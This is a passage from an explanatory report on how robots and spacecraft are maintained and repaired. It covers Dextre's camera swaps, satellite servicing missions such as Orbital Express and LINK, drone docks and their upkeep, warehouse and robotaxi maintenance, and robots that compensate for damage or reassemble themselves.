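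The Canadian Space Agency (2014) called this repair the first robotic self-repair in space. The description is fair if Dextre, the arm and the base count as one machine. But people had noticed the poor pictures, planned the work and controlled the robot, and the new camera had come from Earth. The robot took over only the fitting and some of the fetching in the maintenance loop.

The agency allowed eight days for the operation, with the main work on two of them. A month earlier, two astronauts had replaced a failed backup computer outside the station in a spacewalk of 1 hour and 36 minutes. If Dextre worked for eight hours on each of its two main days, it took about eight hours per camera, or five times as long as the spacewalk. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and astronauts also spend hours preparing to go outside. The extra time mattered little, because controllers could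 work in shifts and nobody had to go outside.

The cameras also show how soon a repair system can run out of suitable parts. Some had been in space since 2001 and had outlasted their planned ten-year life, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Where are the cameras on Canadarm2, Dextre and the mobile base?* (2015). The contractor, MDA, was going to design new cameras to replace them as needed.

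### Robots that needed people

Other repairs to the same robots required spacewalks. Astronauts replaced a faulty wrist joint on Canadarm2 in 2002 and the worn gripping mechanisms at both ends of the arm in 2017 and 2018. On other spacewalks, they greased these mechanisms by hand.

The joint and the grippers were replaceable units, like the cameras, but their designers had intended astronauts to replace them. They were also much more central to the machine. The arm can still move without a camera, which sits on the outside, but a wrist joint carries the arm's load, and removing it separates the arm. Since Canadarm2 normally carries Dextre to its work, a fault in the arm may also keep Dextre from getting there. Greasing was also awkward because the astronauts had to work a tool into the mechanism and put grease on particular surfaces.

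Robonaut 2 was a humanoid robot meant to help the crew by using the same tools they did. It arrived in 2011 as a head, torso and arms, and astronauts fitted its legs in 2014. It then developed electrical faults that the crew could not fix, and NASA brought it back to Earth for repair in 2018. Although its hands could use human tools, it could not repair its own wiring, and Dextre could not help because it works outside the station. The crew still maintain the toilets and the air and water equipment inside the station by hand.

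### What decided who did the work

The circuit-breaker boxes are the clearest comparison, because spacewalkers and Dextre have both exchanged them. Dextre was slow, but it was chosen because using it involved less risk and took less crew time. It could do the work because the boxes had suitable fastenings, the steps were known in advance, and there was usually no hurry.

The design of the part matters a great deal, and the 2005 panel concluded that planning future missions for robots from the start would remove many of its objections. But the refuelling trial suggests that good tools and rehearsal can partly make up for a bad design. With both, a robot might have managed the 111 small screws, because engineers knew where each one was and had built a plate to guide the work.

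Unexpected trouble during a job is a stronger reason to send a person, though that person may not have to find the solution. Engineers on the ground worked out how to remove the stuck handrail, and Massimino carried out their instructions. He was able to apply an unusual force in a cramped space, feel the metal give, and stop in time. A robot would need similar control and the ability to do things its designers had never planned for.

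A repair can also make the next one easier. When the astronauts closed up STIS, they replaced the cover held on by 111 screws with one that needed only two latches and a bolt.

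## Spacecraft that service other satellites

A spacecraft that services free-flying satellites has to find each one, fly up to it and catch it before doing any other work, whereas Dextre is already attached to the Space Station when it exchanges parts there. So far, the servicers that have helped working satellites have mostly towed them or given them a new engine.

### Catching a satellite

The job starts with rendezvous, in which the servicer fires its engines several times to reach nearly the same orbit as the client. It is guided at first by tracking data from the ground and later by its own cameras and laser rangefinders. The servicer usually approaches through a series of zones or stopping points, and may need permission from the ground to continue (Henshaw, Glassner and colleagues, 2022, *Grappling Spacecraft*).

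Next, the servicer matches the client's motion, so that the two stay still relative to each other while both travel at several kilometres a second. A working satellite can hold itself steady, but a dead one will probably be tumbling slowly. The satellite is also hard to see clearly because there is no air to scatter sunlight, so a camera picks up black shadows next to bright glare from the insulation.

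The servicer then captures the client, either by docking directly or by using an arm. A clumsy push could send the client drifting or spinning away, so engineers often program the arm to yield a little on contact. The arms on the shuttle and the Space Station closed three cables around a pin on the client, trapping the pin before anything touched it.

Once the servicer has a firm hold, it can tow the client to another orbit. Refuelling is harder because the servicer has to reach a valve and make a connection that doesn't leak. It can replace a part only if the part is removable and a robot can undo its power and data connectors.

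### The ring left over from launch

Engineers call a satellite "prepared" if it has a fixture for a robot to grip and markings to help the robot line up. Few satellites do, because the extra equipment adds weight and cost. The rest are awkward to hold because the booms that support solar panels and antennas are too lightly built to withstand a robot's grip, and the insulation that covers most of the body tears easily after years in space.

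Every satellite has to be fastened to a rocket for launch, and the fastening stays on it afterwards. On about 75% of satellites, it is a metal hoop called a Marman ring. The ring makes a good handle for a servicing robot because it is strong enough to survive launch, when forces can briefly reach five or six times the satellite's weight. It has no use in orbit, so scratching it does no harm. Most rings also come in one of three standard types, so engineers can design one gripper and one set of vision software for many satellites.

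The ring has drawbacks. It may stick out only a few centimetres, its surface is rather shiny, and on one common model, the Boeing 601, an insulating blanket usually covers it after launch. The main alternative is the nozzle of the engine that many satellites use to reach their final orbit. The nozzle's funnel shape can guide a probe, but not every satellite has such an engine, and firing it after a robot has handled the nozzle carries some risk.

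### Orbital Express

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the whole sequence in 2007 with Orbital Express, a $300 million mission. One rocket carried ASTRO, a servicer with a 3-metre arm, joined to NEXTSat, a smaller client satellite. NEXTSat was prepared for servicing, with a docking adapter, a fixture for the arm, reflectors for ASTRO's laser sensor and markers for its cameras.

In the first transfers, ASTRO sent NEXTSat about 14.5 kg of hydrazine fuel using pressure and another 8.7 kg using a pump, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*. ASTRO's arm also installed a battery that then worked as part of NEXTSat's power system. *Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) reports 15 fuel transfers and eight transfers of a battery or computer over the whole mission. Both components worked after being moved.

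DARPA described these operations as autonomous, but the amount of human involvement varied. The early transfers paused several times so controllers could approve the next step, while the most autonomous ones needed no approvals. The arm guided itself by camera when it caught NEXTSat. Its other movements followed scripts that people had written on the ground and checked in simulation.

Two faults nearly ended the mission. In one, a sign error in the pointing system turned the joined satellites away from the Sun soon after launch. SpaceNews (2007) reported that controllers used NEXTSat's navigation system to keep ASTRO's solar panels in sunlight until they could upload a software fix. The mission might have ended there if the satellites had launched separately. NEXTSat, the client, had kept its servicer ASTRO working, much like one robot in a mutually repairing pair, although people arranged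 this.

The second fault came in May, when the computer that processed ASTRO's sensor data failed during a rendezvous test. The satellites drifted about 6 km apart before controllers worked out a path back (Clark, 2007, *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*). ASTRO then flew the final approach and docked without help. The team spent nearly a month studying the fault before separating the satellites again.

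Controllers recovered from both faults with new software or instructions and needed no spare parts. In one last test, ASTRO backed more than 400 km away from NEXTSat, far beyond the range of its sensors, and found it again after controllers gave it a rough position from ground tracking. DARPA switched both satellites off that July, while they still had working life left.

### Tows and attached engines

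Commercial servicing has concentrated on geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. A satellite there needs fuel to hold its position, so its owner has to retire it when the fuel runs out, even if everything else works. Rob Hauge, president of Northrop Grumman's subsidiary SpaceLogistics, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this happens to 10 to 20 satellites a year (*US Bets on On-Orbit Satellite Servicing with 4 Missions in 2026*). Geostationary satellites are large and expensive, and they share one orbital plane, so a servicer can travel between them without using much fuel. Satellites in low orbits are usually cheaper and often not worth the cost of a repair.

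SpaceLogistics' first servicing spacecraft was the Mission Extension Vehicle, which docks with a satellite and takes over its steering. One docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901 in February 2020, and another with Intelsat 10-02 in April 2021. Each contract was for five more years of service. Neither satellite had a docking port, so each vehicle pushed a probe into its satellite's engine nozzle and pulled itself tight against the launch ring.

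The attached vehicle provides propulsion but repairs nothing. It transfers no fuel to the client satellite, whose own parts continue to wear out. If the vehicle leaves, the client is no better able to hold its position than before. The method works on old satellites because it requires so little of them, but it occupies a whole spacecraft for years. The first vehicle did not release Intelsat 901 until 2025, after moving it to a disposal orbit.

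In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 spacecraft docked with a defunct Beidou navigation satellite and towed it out of the way, into an orbit that rises to about 3,000 km above the geostationary belt. China released few details, and most of what is publicly known comes from organisations that track satellites from the ground.

SpaceLogistics' next design separates the robot from the engine, so that the robot can install an engine on one satellite and move on to the next. Its Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on 21 July 2026 with three Mission Extension Pods, small propulsion units with their own fuel. The vehicle has two arms, each with seven joints and a drive that accepts different tools, according to Winget (2026), in *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit*. It will use the arms to attach the pods to client satellites. Spaceflight Now reported in *SpaceX launches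 novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026) that the first clients include satellites owned by Optus and SES, and that a pod could add up to eight years to a satellite's life.

The vehicle's electric engines are efficient but weak, so the journey will take about a year, and installation can't begin until around mid-2027. Even if all three pods work, they will serve less than a third of the satellites that run out of fuel in a typical year, and any further pods will have to come from Earth.

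Some of the other planned jobs are closer to repair. James Shoemaker, who manages the programme at DARPA, told the magazine that something unexpected goes wrong with a geostationary satellite about three times a year. A hinge may stick, for example, and leave a solar panel partly folded. Operators sometimes rock the satellite to free the hinge, which uses fuel, and they often can't see what is wrong. The Mission Robotic Vehicle could take close-up pictures and perhaps free the hinge with an arm. It could also attach new sensors. DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites* sets a goal of dozens of operations over several years.

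### Refuelling

Refuelling would let a satellite keep using its own engine, and the servicer could leave as soon as it finished. NASA attempted a very hard version of this with OSAM-1, a mission to catch and refuel Landsat 7, an Earth-observation satellite with no fittings for the purpose. Dextre had already rehearsed this kind of refuelling on a mock-up at the Space Station. NASA also gave OSAM-1 a third arm to assemble an antenna, and equipment to manufacture a 10-metre beam.

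In October 2023 NASA's inspector general warned that OSAM-1 would probably exceed its $2.05 billion budget and miss its launch date of December 2026. NASA decided to stop the project in February 2024. Congress then provided $227 million for it and asked the agency to consider a smaller mission that could still launch in 2026. NASA concluded that the smaller mission would be risky and of little value to the industry, and began shutting the project down in October 2024.

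NASA's *On-orbit Servicing, Assembly, and Manufacturing 1 (OSAM-1)* attributes the project's cancellation to technical, cost and schedule problems, and to the lack of a partner committed to taking over the technology. Partners were lacking because the industry had been moving away from refuelling satellites that weren't designed for it. It is probably easier to put a refuelling port on new satellites than to build a robot that can open up existing ones.

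China may already have refuelled a satellite in geostationary orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two Chinese satellites docked there in June 2025 and carried out the first refuelling at that height. The two were Shijian-25 and Shijian-21, the spacecraft that had towed the Beidou satellite, so if the transfer happened, one servicer refuelled another. SpaceNews' *Chinese startup tests flexible robotic arm in space for on-orbit servicing* reports only that they "appear to have completed" refuelling tests. Trackers on the ground can see two satellites come together and separate, but they can't see fuel moving between tanks.

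The SpaceNews article mainly covers a smaller test by the Chinese company Sustain Space in March 2026. A flexible arm on its Xiyuan-0 satellite practised refuelling with a port on the same satellite. The arm followed a programmed sequence in one test and a human operator's commands in another. It also steered by camera and drew while controlling how hard it pressed. The company did not report transferring any fuel, and the tests did not involve catching a second satellite.

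Satellite makers who want to fit a refueling port still have to choose between designs. The US Space Force has approved two, Orbit Fab's RAFTI and Northrop Grumman's Passive Refueling Module. In February 2026 it asked companies whether they could refuel satellites with either port by 2030, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Surveys Industry For Refueling Tech*. One aim of Orbital Express was a servicing interface that anyone could use. Nearly twenty years later, servicers still could not agree on a connector, according to the headline of SatNews' *I Can't Refuel You. I'm Sorry* (2026).

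Satellite owners gain little from a refuelling port until there are tankers, and tanker companies have no customers until satellites have ports. Even a common port wouldn't guarantee a market. SpaceNews' *Space Force seeks market answers on in-orbit refueling* points out that satellites may need different propellants, and that refuelling one may cost more than replacing it.

Some government buyers are already choosing satellites that can be serviced. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Accelerates On-Orbit Refueling* that the Space Force will require refuelable satellites for the first time in its RG-XX programme. NASA's Roman telescope, which launched in 2026, has a grapple fixture and a fuelling port that a robot can use, although no servicer is yet available to reach its operating position 1.5 million km from Earth.

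Albon also describes an American test due in 2027, in which a tanker called Provisioner is to refuel a satellite, fill up at a depot in orbit, and then refuel the satellite again. With a depot, a tanker could keep working after its first load ran out, although rockets would still have to bring the fuel from Earth.

### LINK and the Swift telescope

NASA's Swift observatory had studied gamma-ray bursts since 2004. By 2025, unusually strong solar activity had expanded the Earth's upper atmosphere, and the extra drag was pulling the telescope down. That September, NASA gave Katalyst Space Technologies a $30 million contract to raise its orbit back to 600 km. Swift had cost about $500 million, so the attempt looked worth the money despite the risk.

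Swift had no grapple fixture, but it could still point itself accurately, which would have made it easier to catch. Katalyst's spacecraft, LINK, had three arms to grab it and three electric thrusters to push it higher. LINK launched on 3 July 2026, about nine months after NASA signed the contract. That was less than a quarter of the time allowed to develop the robot NASA had planned to send to Hubble.

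LINK turned itself with three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the spacecraft rotates the other way without using propellant. About a week after launch, the power switch for one wheel failed. Katalyst changed the software and operating procedures to prevent a repeat. Later in July, a valve in the small thrusters stopped responding and LINK began to spin. Mission leader Kieran Wilson explained in Smith's *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (2026) that another power switch then failed. This left LINK with one usable wheel.

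Katalyst's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, told The Space Review for *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (2026) that the first wheel stopped because power electronics had overheated and burned out switches. Ground tests had not revealed the interaction between the flight software, guidance system and hardware that caused the heat. Neither wheel was itself at fault. Lee said the second was lost in a "slightly different" way, but did not explain how.

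Engineers regained control with LINK's thrusters, but this left too little propellant for a useful boost. They also doubted that LINK could still grip the telescope safely. On 19 August, NASA and Katalyst called off the rescue and turned the rest of the flight into a technology test. LINK extended all three arms, fired its three electric thrusters together, and came within 12 to 15 km of Swift, according to NASA (2026).

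In August, NASA said it had no plans for a second attempt. LINK re-entered the atmosphere and burned up on 25 September. NASA ended Swift's science mission in October, and the telescope came down over North Sumatra on 4 November, as Xinhua reported in *NASA confirms Swift observatory has re-entered Earth's atmosphere* (2026).

LINK never got close enough to Swift to attempt a capture, so its failure is little evidence of whether a robot can catch an unprepared satellite. The parts that failed were ordinary ones that could fail on any satellite, and more time for testing might have exposed the overheating. But a servicer's arms are useful only if the spacecraft itself is dependable. A technician could probably have replaced the switches on the ground, but nobody could repair LINK in orbit while Swift continued to lose altitude.

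### Work that stays on the ground

People handled much of the maintenance loop in all these missions. They noticed that a satellite was short of fuel or losing height, decided whether to save it, and planned the visit. Henshaw and colleagues explain that most spacecraft detect faults by alerting controllers when a reading such as temperature leaves its expected range. This can produce false alarms, and people have to work out what, if anything, is wrong. After LINK began to spin, Katalyst's engineers worked around the clock, and NASA sent specialists to help.

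Spacecraft can do some of their own planning. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested software that could run the spacecraft for days at a time, and an Earth-observing satellite has scheduled its own photographs of volcanoes. Servicing spacecraft have been less autonomous. The Mission Robotic Vehicle's robotic system moves through states that its programmers defined in advance, and people on the ground plan the main arm movements.

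This is partly out of caution, since one bad movement could wreck a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing power is also limited. In 2021, one widely used flight computer had a single processor core running at no more than 750 MHz, far slower than an ordinary laptop. A slow onboard computer matters less for planning and diagnosis, which engineers already do on the ground. Better software on the ground could take over some of that work without new hardware in orbit, except when a decision can't wait for a signal from Earth.

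Building and launching the servicer will be harder to automate. Every servicer, pod and load of fuel so far, and every rocket that carried them, has come from factories on Earth. Katalyst got LINK ready in time partly because its suppliers, who liked the idea of rescuing a telescope, put its orders for critical components ahead of other customers' orders.

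## Docks, battery swaps and warehouse fleets

Few satellites are ever reached by a servicing spacecraft, but a drone kept in a dock is serviced after every flight, usually with nobody nearby. Machines on Earth are easier to reach and may need the same job hundreds of times a year, so it can be worth building equipment just for that job.

### One flight from a drone dock

DJI, a large Chinese drone maker, sells docks for drones that patrol, map and inspect. Its Dock 3 is a weatherproof box with a lid, a landing pad, a charger and an air conditioner, and it holds one drone. The flight manual from DJI (2025) describes a cycle that needs nobody on site:

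1. A person plans a route in DJI's software. Before the flight, the dock checks the wind, rain, temperature and state of the equipment.
2. The drone powers on, the lid opens, the drone takes off, and the lid closes.
3. The drone flies back by satellite positioning, corrected to within centimetres, and uses four markers on the landing pad to locate the dock.
4. After it lands, the lid closes while the propellers turn slowly and fold, so that the lid doesn't break them.
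5. The drone uploads its pictures and switches off, and the dock recharges it.

DJI says recharging takes 27 minutes if the drone lands with 15% of its charge left. The air conditioner keeps the box at a suitable temperature, and in cold weather the dock keeps the battery warm so the drone can take off at any time.

The system can deal with some faults by itself. If the lid won't open, the drone flies to an alternate landing site that the installers chose in advance. If it loses contact with the dock, it hovers 5 metres above the ground until its battery runs low, then flies to the same site. Someone probably then has to go and put it back in the dock. If the installers never set an alternate site, the drone may crash-land.

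The battery also monitors its own condition. Once it reaches the end of its rated life, the dock blocks flights with it until a person brings a new one.

### Swapping the battery instead of charging it

In October 2026 DJI launched Dock 4, which swaps the drone's battery. *DJI présente le Dock 4 et le Matrice 5TD* (Fred, 2026) reports that a mechanism in the dock removes the battery, recharges it and puts it back in the drone. DJI (2026) says a swap takes 25 seconds. *DJI’s first battery-swapping dock gets drones recharged and back in the air* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the drone can take off again within 45 seconds of landing, and that other companies already had docks that swap batteries.

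The new drone can fly for nearly an hour. If it made 45-minute flights one after another, it would be in the air for 15 hours a day with a 27-minute recharge between flights, or about 23.6 hours with a 45-second turnaround. The dock could keep up, since it charges two packs at once and each takes 27 minutes to go from 15% to 95%.

But a drone that flies more also wears out faster. DJI rates each battery pack for 400 cycles, and this drone would make about 31 flights a day. If each flight counts as a cycle, it would use up the equivalent of one pack's rated life every 13 days. If the service intervals for DJI's older Dock 2 apply, it would also need new propellers every 13 days, and new motors and a new frame every 38 days. Few owners would fly a drone this hard, but faster battery swaps don't reduce the need for other maintenance and may make it necessary sooner.

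### The work left for people

The maintenance manual for Dock 2, from DJI (2024), has a detailed schedule of human work. Each job falls due when the first of its limits is reached:

| Job | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Clean and inspect the dock, update the software | Every 6 months or 1,500 flights |
| Also replace the dock's worn parts | Every year or 3,000 flights |
| Service the drone and replace its propellers | Every year, 300 flight hours or 1,000 flights |
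| Also replace its motors, arms and frame | Every 2 years, 900 flight hours or 3,000 flights |
| Replace a flight battery | After 400 cycles |

Inspecting a dock takes a lot of varied manual work. The technician clears away weeds, ant nests and rat nests, checks that new buildings don't block the signal, and turns the cups of the wind gauge by hand. To see under the landing pad, they remove rubber covers and screws, then lift the pad off. They also brush out the air filters, and clean and test the fan. At dusty, salty or polluted sites, the interval between inspections drops to three months.

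Changing a propeller is fiddly too. On the Dock 3 drone, a technician has to remove both propellers from the motor, discard the old screws and washers, and put glue on the new screws. They then tighten the screws with the screwdriver held upright, and turn the propellers to feel for unusual resistance. DJI (2026) recommends replacing these propellers after 450 flights to reduce the risk of icing.

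DJI's schedule doesn't include how long the jobs take, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose 100 drones each make two 25-minute flights a day. That is 730 flights and about 300 hours in the air per drone each year, so the yearly and half-yearly limits apply. The hours in this table are guesses:

| Job | Times a year per drone | Hours each time | Hours a year for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
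| Inspect the dock and check the drone | 2 | 3 | 600 |
| Service the drone in a workshop | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Extra change of propellers or battery | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Travel to the dock | 3 | 2 | 600 |
| **Total** | | | **1,700** |

That is about one full-time technician for 100 drones, or a little over three minutes of human work for each hour of flight. If every dock were at a harsh site, two more inspections a year would raise the total to 2,700 hours. Putting all the docks at one site would eliminate most of the travel. The estimate leaves out breakdowns and the people who plan and watch the flights.

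The resulting maintenance ratio is about 0.06, well below the level at which a fleet could no longer maintain itself. If robots took ten times as long to do the same work, the ratio would be nearly 0.6.

### A robot that changes its own battery

Dock 4 contains the battery-swapping machinery, so the drone only has to land in the right place. By contrast, Walker S2, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company UBTech, changes its own battery.

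Walker S2 carries two 48-volt battery packs. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four hours of standing, the robot goes to a charging pod, moves the used pack to a charging slot and fits a fresh one. The swap takes under three minutes, according to *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (Edwards, 2025). A robot that stopped for three minutes after every two hours of walking would lose about 2.4% of its time, plus the walk to the pod.

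The robot has to stay switched on while it removes part of its own power supply. Edwards mentions a backup battery that keeps it running. UBTECH describes a design that can switch between running on two batteries and running on one, so the backup may be the other main pack. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025), the packs sit in a standard compartment made for quick changes. The robot uses both arms to exchange them. The designers made the packs easy to remove, like the instruments on Hubble.

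Swap stations for electric cars work more like Dock 4. The driver pulls in, the station changes the battery in a few minutes, and the car drives off. Notebookcheck reports that CATL, the world's largest battery maker, plans to build thousands of these stations in China.

A station can serve many cars with one set of machinery, which helps to justify its cost. But if the machinery breaks, every car due to use it has to wait or go elsewhere. Walker S2 needs only a fairly simple pod, because the robot already has arms for its other work. However, a Walker with a broken arm can't change its battery, so an arm fault may soon leave it without power. A second robot could help if it could reach the battery compartment.

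UBTech advertises round-the-clock operation, but there is little evidence yet of how well the system holds up over months of work. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s and called the project "early concept testing", according to MERICS, a think tank that studies China. Even if every swap works, it only keeps the robot powered, and the robot still can't replace a worn joint in its own arm.

### Do more robots need more technicians?

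Warehouses have far larger robot fleets. GeekWire reported that Amazon employed about 1.2 million people in its warehouses when it deployed its millionth robot in 2025. People still do the repairs, as they do on AutoStore's grids.

Amazon's Reliability & Maintenance Engineering department does this work. According to the job advert for a *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician* at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, the technician leads others in installing and repairing automated packaging and distribution equipment. The technician also designs solutions to difficult problems, so the job involves much more than replacing parts on a schedule.

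Amazon often presents robots as a source of maintenance jobs. Taken at face value, the 30% increase in maintenance staff at Shreveport supports the claim that more robots mean more maintenance staff per site.

The figure may be a planning estimate rather than a count of the people who work at Shreveport, because Amazon has also said that its next-generation sites in general "will require" 30% more of these employees. We also can't tell from a percentage how many technicians the building has.

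The buildings also differ in the kinds of robots they use. Shreveport was the first Amazon site to combine eight different robot systems, according to Fortune (2024). One, a storage system called Sequoia, has thousands of mobile robots and can hold 30 million products. Another, Sparrow, is an arm that picks up individual goods. If most of the extra robots are small and simple, maintenance labour per robot would fall without any robot becoming easier to maintain. But maintaining eight systems probably requires a wider range of skills than maintaining one system with the same number of robots.

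The need for maintenance technicians may depend more on the complexity of the equipment than on the number of machines. Amazon reported in an article on its workforce that Jackie Underberg, a director of engineering research at the company, expected it to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians. She reasoned that more complicated equipment, such as arms that stack goods on pallets, needs people to monitor, calibrate and troubleshoot it.

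A site can also hire more technicians while its total staff shrinks. eWeek's *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%* cites the 30% figure alongside a Wall Street Journal finding that the average number of employees per Amazon site had fallen to a 16-year low. Suppose a site has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in maintenance. A 30% increase in maintenance staff adds 15 jobs, so the site's total falls if automation removes at least 16 others.

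The claim is therefore probably true of individual warehouses that install a lot of new equipment, but it is weak evidence of how much upkeep each robot needs. Labour per robot is a more useful measure of how close a fleet is to running without people. It seems to be falling, though there is no evidence from Shreveport that it will reach zero.

### Robotaxi depots

Robotaxi fleets divide the work in much the same way. In early 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove themselves to a depot when they needed charging, but people there plugged them in and cleaned the cabins, and mechanics changed the tyres. Small wipers and sprayers cleaned some of the sensors on the road, though people still had to clean and check them at the depot. Tesla had demonstrated wireless charging and a robot arm that vacuums the cabin, but these demonstrations fell far short of routine nightly use at a depot.

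Waymo's cars also couldn't drive away if a passenger left a door open, so in Atlanta the company tried paying DoorDash delivery drivers to close them. Closing a car door automatically is not a difficult robotics problem, since many minivans have motorized doors. Waymo's cars didn't, and paying a nearby driver was easier than refitting the fleet. The company planned to put self-closing doors on later vehicles.

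### Why people still open the machines

Machines now handle much of the charging, and some can swap their batteries. Many can also report a fault, and some can take themselves out of service. A person still nearly always has to open the machine to replace a worn or broken part.

One reason is that robots need charging far more often than servicing. The docked drone in the estimate above needs power 730 times a year, new propellers once or twice a year, and new motors every other year. If Amazon's Proteus runs around the clock, it charges itself about 1,100 times between visits to the technicians, which happen every 13 weeks. A machine that only did the servicing would mostly stand idle, unlike one that only does the charging, which is busy all year.

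If a technician costs $50 an hour, the 17 hours of work each drone needs a year cost $850. The two dock inspections account for $300 of that, excluding travel. A robot that could lift out a landing pad and clear a rat's nest would not be worth stationing at every dock to save $300 a year.

Workshop servicing is a better prospect because the drones can all go to one place. Servicing 100 drones costs about $20,000 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for a robot and the engineers to set it up, but the $2 million a year for 10,000 drones might. The designers could also help by replacing the glued screws with a latch, much as they made the battery easy for Dock 4 to pull out. The main obstacle to automating scheduled changes of a known part is therefore probably economic.

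Unexpected faults are harder for robots to handle. DJI instructs owners in its manual to send the whole drone back to the factory if a motor jams or makes a strange noise, if screws at the ends of the arms are loose, or if there are signs of water in the ports. It doesn't want even a trained person to attempt these repairs on site. A robot would have to work out what had gone wrong inside, get to it without causing more damage, and judge whether the repaired drone was safe to fly. Having more drones to service would spread the cost of developing such a robot, but it wouldn't make the diagnosis easier.

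The cost of human labour also depends on where the machine is. A technician can drive to a dock in an hour or two, so a slow robot is little use there. A slow robot was more useful at the Space Station, where the alternative was a spacewalk.

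## Modular robots that repair and copy themselves

One way to spare people from opening robots by hand is to build the whole robot from modules, standard units that can join and separate. In principle, such a robot could shed a worn joint and fit a new one, or assemble another robot from a pile of spares. Work on robots that repair or copy themselves involves four quite different abilities:

- **Compensation:** a damaged robot finds another way to move, but the damage remains.
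- **Reconnection:** working modules that have come apart find each other and join up again.
- **Exchange:** a robot removes a faulty module and fits a good one.
- **Copying:** a robot assembles another like itself from modules that somebody else has made.

Compensation has probably advanced furthest. It needs no spare parts, and engineers can develop most of it in simulation.

### Walking on a damaged leg

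A robot that loses part of a leg often can't walk properly because its gait depends on an intact body. It could try new movements until one worked, but this used to take a huge number of attempts. The computer scientist Josh Bongard told Scientific American that this would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, moved most of the attempts into software. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its software began without a plan of how the limbs connected. It worked as follows:

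1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates 15 models of the body that might explain the recordings.
3. It looks for the movement on which those models disagree most, and the robot makes that movement next.
4. After 16 rounds, the software takes the most accurate model and uses it to find a gait in simulation.

The software chooses movements for which its models of the robot's body predict different results, because a movement can't show which model is right if they all predict the same result. In 30 runs, this method found the correct body plan more often than random movements did, with the same number of physical actions and about 250,000 simulations.

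When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, detected that the leg was shorter and found a new gait. The task was easier because the software considered only changes in limb size after the damage.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for a robot to adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot starts work, a computer prepares a map that predicts how well thousands of behaviours will perform. After damage, the robot tries a promising behaviour, revises its predictions and tries again. A six-legged robot with a broken leg adjusted in two minutes, according to Physics Today's *Damaged robot can adapt and keep going* (2014). A repairer would still have to diagnose the fault.

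More recent controllers adapt in seconds. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one controller in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. It uses a long record of recent movements to adjust to the body it controls. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place until the controller began swinging the thighs much further, which took 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text and tens of seconds according to a caption. The training had included neither kind of damage.

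*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates how far each joint of a four-legged robot can move and how much the robot's trunk weighs. In simulation, it identified a change within 0.4 seconds. A real Go2 robot kept walking with a fully locked leg, and with a 5 kg load, where controllers that didn't adapt failed. The estimates might also help a repairer, since they indicate which joint is stuck.

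Real damage could be harder to handle. Both teams locked the joints through software, but a joint that has actually seized might also slip or overheat. Li and colleagues tested their physical robot only on flat ground at a fixed speed.

A robot working alone also can't count on someone to set it upright between attempts. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes a method that starts each attempt from wherever the last one left the robot. The method improved the final gait of a six-legged robot after amputations, fractures and locked joints, but all 108 tests were in simulation.

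Software can compensate for damaged sensing too. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), researchers cut soft actuators that also sense force and torque. Adapting the software reduced the sensing errors by 87% on average without repairing the cuts.

A modular body gives the software more options for coping with damage. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from up to five modules. Each module is a ball containing a motor, a battery and a processor, with a straight link on either side. It can roll, turn and jump by itself, so a severed leg can still move. The researchers trained a controller to cope with amputations, and their four-legged robot kept moving after losing modules in several ways, but it couldn't reattach them.

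Compensating for damage could still make maintenance much easier, because a damaged robot that can still reach the workshop doesn't need anyone to fetch it, unlike an AutoStore robot stuck on its grid.

### Reassembly after a kick

If a robot comes apart at its joints and nothing else breaks, it can recover without spare parts. *Towards Robotic Self-reassembly After Explosion* (Yim, Shirmohammadi and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot built to do this from 15 modules in three clusters of five. Screws held each cluster together, but only magnets held the clusters to each other, so a blow would probably separate the clusters before it broke anything.

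The researchers kicked the robot in the middle as it walked on two legs, and it fell into three pieces. It recovered like this:

1. The clusters stopped getting replies to their infrared messages, which showed that they had come apart.
2. Each cluster used an accelerometer to find which way was up, and righted itself.
3. The clusters flashed lights in different patterns. Two of them turned until their cameras picked up each other's lights, then moved together. The magnets pulled them into contact over the last centimetre.
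4. The joined pair found the third cluster in the same way.
5. The complete robot stood up and went on walking.

Software on the robot directed the whole sequence, but Yim and colleagues reported no success rate or recovery time and didn't consider broken electronics or damaged structures. Breaking into pieces is also one of the easiest faults for a robot to diagnose. They suggested that a robot with some damaged modules could reassemble itself with those modules in the least important places, but they didn't test this.

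### Exchanging a module

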